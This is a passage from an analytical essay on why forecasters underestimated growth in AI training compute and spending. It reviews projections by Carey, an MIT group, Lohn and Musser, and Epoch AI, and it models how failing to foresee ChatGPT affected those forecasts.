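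That calculation has the benefit of hindsight, because the researchers published the growth rate in 2024 and included GPT-4 in the data. Someone who looked at the records in 2021 would have seen growth slowing. A forum post from that year, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, points out that compute for the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the three years before. Cost looked even flatter, since AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, had cost around $10 million in 2017 with its preliminary experiments, and GPT-3 cost about half as much three years later.

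The rise appears steady only when one collects many models instead of following the record holder, and even then the models are scattered widely around the trend line. In early 2022, researchers later associated with Epoch AI did this for compute and found that it doubled every six months, or quadrupled each year. If a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing each year, as the cost study assumes, spending had to be rising about 2.9-fold a year. XPT's participants could therefore have read about a fast and fairly steady trend a few months before they started. The Metaculus forecasters of April 2021 had only OpenAI's steeper trend.

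### Analysts who expected the growth to stop

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis that made the compute trend famous, found that training compute had grown 300,000-fold between those two systems, or about tenfold a year. OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy. Companies already owned far more hardware than that for running their products and could use some of it for training, so OpenAI argued that the trend could last "several more years" if the incentives were strong enough, though cost would eventually limit it.

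*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimates how long spending could keep up with the growth in compute used by the largest AI experiments, starting from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while computing became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that the richest technology companies could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google. At that rate, the cost would rise from $10 million to $20 billion, or 3.3 factors of ten, in roughly 3.7 to 4.6 years. The American government could sustain the trend for five or six years by spending 1% of national output, and much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four more.

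Carey called these upper bounds, and the trend broke long before reaching them. If it had continued for 3.7 years, to the spring of 2022, the largest training run would have used about 13 million petaFLOPS-days. PaLM, which Google published that spring, used about 29,000. Carey was right that tenfold growth could not last, although no company had come close to his budget limit. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, whom Carey quotes, had told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years. Brockman was paying about as much attention to compute as anyone, and his forecast was far too high.

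In July 2020, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues at MIT took a gloomier view of the same growth in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They collected 1,058 papers and estimated how much computing each improvement had needed. On ImageNet, the computing needed grew with at least the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took at least 512 times as much. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% would have taken about 100,000 times as much computing and cost around $100 billion, which they did not expect anyone to pay. They concluded that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable" and that the field would need much more efficient methods.

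Their own data included some of those methods. When they added a time trend to their ImageNet estimates, three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, algorithms alone would make up the missing factor of 100,000 in 15 years, though the researchers suspected that such gains helped less at the cutting edge.

Nobody has spent $100 billion on an image classifier, so the projection has not failed. But the systems the paper gave as examples of extravagance cost millions of dollars, and developers have since spent hundreds of millions on one model. The projected ImageNet run would take about 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest language models were trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within a factor of 100 of a figure the paper treated as out of reach.

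The most detailed case came in January 2022, just before the misses. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended OpenAI's trend and estimated its cost. On that trend, the largest training run would have cost $450 million by the end of 2021. The cost would pass that of the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, in May 2023, and US GDP in June 2026. If the price of computing halved every four years, the cost would pass US GDP only five months later. By the end of 2025, training a single model would take every AI chip in every data centre three years.

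Lohn and Musser therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years and suspected that it already had, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied. They were right about the break but less accurate about what would follow. They expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, and developers to turn towards adapting existing models. They also suggested that GPT-4 was late because OpenAI had moved on to products such as the programming tool Codex. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months later.

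Their estimate for GPT-4 was still good. They assumed it would be 100 times as large as GPT-3 and calculated that it would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days. Epoch AI's range for the real GPT-4 converts to between 93,000 and 460,000 petaFLOPS-days. The two analysts came close on the compute of the next big model even though they assumed the wrong design and were telling policymakers that the strategy behind it was nearing its limits. Since Gopher, the newest of the large models they discuss, the training compute of the largest runs has grown several hundred-fold.

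Carey, the MIT group, and Lohn and Musser had all studied compute growth closely, so none of them neglected it. A reader who trusted them would have forecast less compute, and probably slower progress, than a reader who didn't know their work and extended past scores.

AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* describes how knowing the trend could also lower a forecast. If compute had been growing faster than people thought, a given increase in compute had improved results less than they thought. Suppose a test score rose 11 points while compute rose 300,000-fold, or about 5.5 factors of ten. Each factor of ten then added about two points. Someone who believed that compute had grown only tenfold would attribute all 11 points to one factor of ten. If compute is expected to grow by one more factor of ten, that person predicts a gain of 11 points, while someone who knows the trend predicts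 about two. Fast growth was also less likely to last, which lowers the informed forecast further.

This works only if compute is about to slow. Someone who expects compute to keep growing at the same rate will predict the same progress as before, whatever the returns. But people who had read Carey, or Lohn and Musser, had good reasons to expect a slowdown, so it's far from obvious that a chart of compute would have raised people's forecasts in 2021 and 2022.

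### Longer waits for chips and buildings

Epoch AI bases its 2025 forecast of a slowdown on long lead times as well as cautious investors. Renting chips for less than $30 million takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A new data centre costing around $3 billion takes one to two years, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. At about $300 billion, developers would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between deciding on a project and using it, and investors must wait that much longer to learn whether the last project paid off.

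OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Because of the longer waits, Epoch AI expects one in about 2035 instead. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two, because a developer can use a larger share of its chips to train one model.

It's too early to judge this forecast, and the signs so far are mixed. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, the sort of delay Epoch AI had in mind. But xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since. Money may become the tighter limit. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capex at the five largest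 spenders was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or borrow to keep growing at the same rate.

### If results drive the spending

In Davidson's model, spending on the largest run grows steadily until wakeup and then jumps. A forecaster who uses such a model and underestimates how fast AI will improve will put wakeup too late, and so forecast too little spending and compute. Anyone who later compares the compute forecast with the outcome will find a large error and may blame compute neglect, although the first mistake was about capabilities.

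The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose spending grows by a factor g a year before wakeup and G a year after it. For any date after both the real wakeup and the expected one, a forecaster who expects wakeup d years too late will forecast spending too low by a factor of

(G ÷ g)^d.

This calculation treats ChatGPT as the real wakeup. The cost of training runs grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year before it (g) and about 3.2 a year after it (G), based on $40 million for GPT-4 in early 2023 and about $400 million for GPT-4.5 two years later. Each year of delay then makes the forecast too low by a factor of 1.3. Capex gives the same ratio, since it grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year before ChatGPT and 1.7 a year after.

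The end of 2024 came just over two years after ChatGPT's release. If XPT's forecasters had got the old trend right and only failed to foresee ChatGPT, their forecasts would have been too low by a factor of about 1.8. They were too low by a factor of about five. On a logarithmic scale, failing to foresee ChatGPT accounts for at most a little over a third of that miss. The rest comes from expecting much slower growth than the trend already showed, so this part of the record favours the compute explanation. The estimate of G is rough because it rests on two models whose costs may come from different methods, but a lower value would mean that ChatGPT explains even less of the miss.

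That excuse doesn't apply to Davidson's own figures either. He put growth in spending on the largest training run at 1.9-fold a year before wakeup, but researchers measured 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. Cotra erred in the other direction. She expected a $1 billion run in 2025, but the cost trend doesn't reach that price until the start of 2027.

If each model's success pays for a somewhat larger successor, spending follows a smooth trend, which a forecaster can extend without predicting any particular success. Feedback from results to spending therefore excuses a low forecast only when spending suddenly responds differently, as capex did after ChatGPT. Such changes may be rare. OpenAI extended its data back to 1959 and concluded that AI's booms and busts had little effect on the compute researchers used. But the experiments of those decades were cheap enough for ordinary research budgets,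 so they may be a poor guide to a time when one training run needs the approval of a company's board.

The XPT results can't show whether participants expected little spending because they doubted the models. Tournament organisers could find out by asking conditional questions, such as how much the largest run will cost if some model passes 50% on MATH by next June. If a forecaster gets that figure right but their overall spending forecast is too low, they underestimated what AI would achieve. If the conditional figure is also too low, they misjudged how companies respond to success or never looked at what companies were already spending.
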